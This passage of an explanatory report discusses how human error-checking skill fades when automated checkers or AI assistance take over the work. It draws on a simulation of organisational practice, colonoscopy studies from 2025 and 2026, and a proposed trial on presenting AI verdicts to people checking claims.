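All these measures assume that people can recognise an error if they look for it. Gan and Gan model what happens to that ability when an automated checker does most of the work. A better checker leaves fewer errors for human skill to prevent, so an organisation has less reason to pay for practice. Their simulation compares organisations that have grown used to different checkers:

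| Errors caught | With a less informative checker | With a more informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Ten periods after it fails | 77.8% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with assumed rates of learning and forgetting, not from measurements. They illustrate how an organisation can reasonably decide to cut practice and then be nearly helpless when the checker fails.

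Telling staff to be more suspicious helps only up to a point. In the model, the organisation with the better checker could raise its initial catch rate from 21.5% to 50.6% by flagging 20% of sound work instead of 5%. Someone would then have to deal with the extra false alarms.

Retraining also takes time. If people lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to help, an organisation has to start about 37% above the level it needs (1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37). Gan and Gan point to professions that already require regular practice. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. For people who check AI output, Gan and Gan suggest a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests without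 the tool, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the standard.

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational and compared two periods, so it can't separate lost skill from reduced effort or a different mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in expert reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may have contributed.

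A later trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI assistance. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
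| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, and many doctors had done only about 100 procedures with AI, so the trial doesn't rule out skill loss after years of use. Like the 2025 study, the trial had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

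If skill does fade, the way a tool presents its answers may matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a trial, not yet run, in which some people see an AI's verdict on a claim immediately, while others must first judge the evidence themselves. Comparison groups would practise without AI or not practise at all. Everyone would later judge new claims without AI, which would show whether deciding first preserves the ability to check as well as the willingness.
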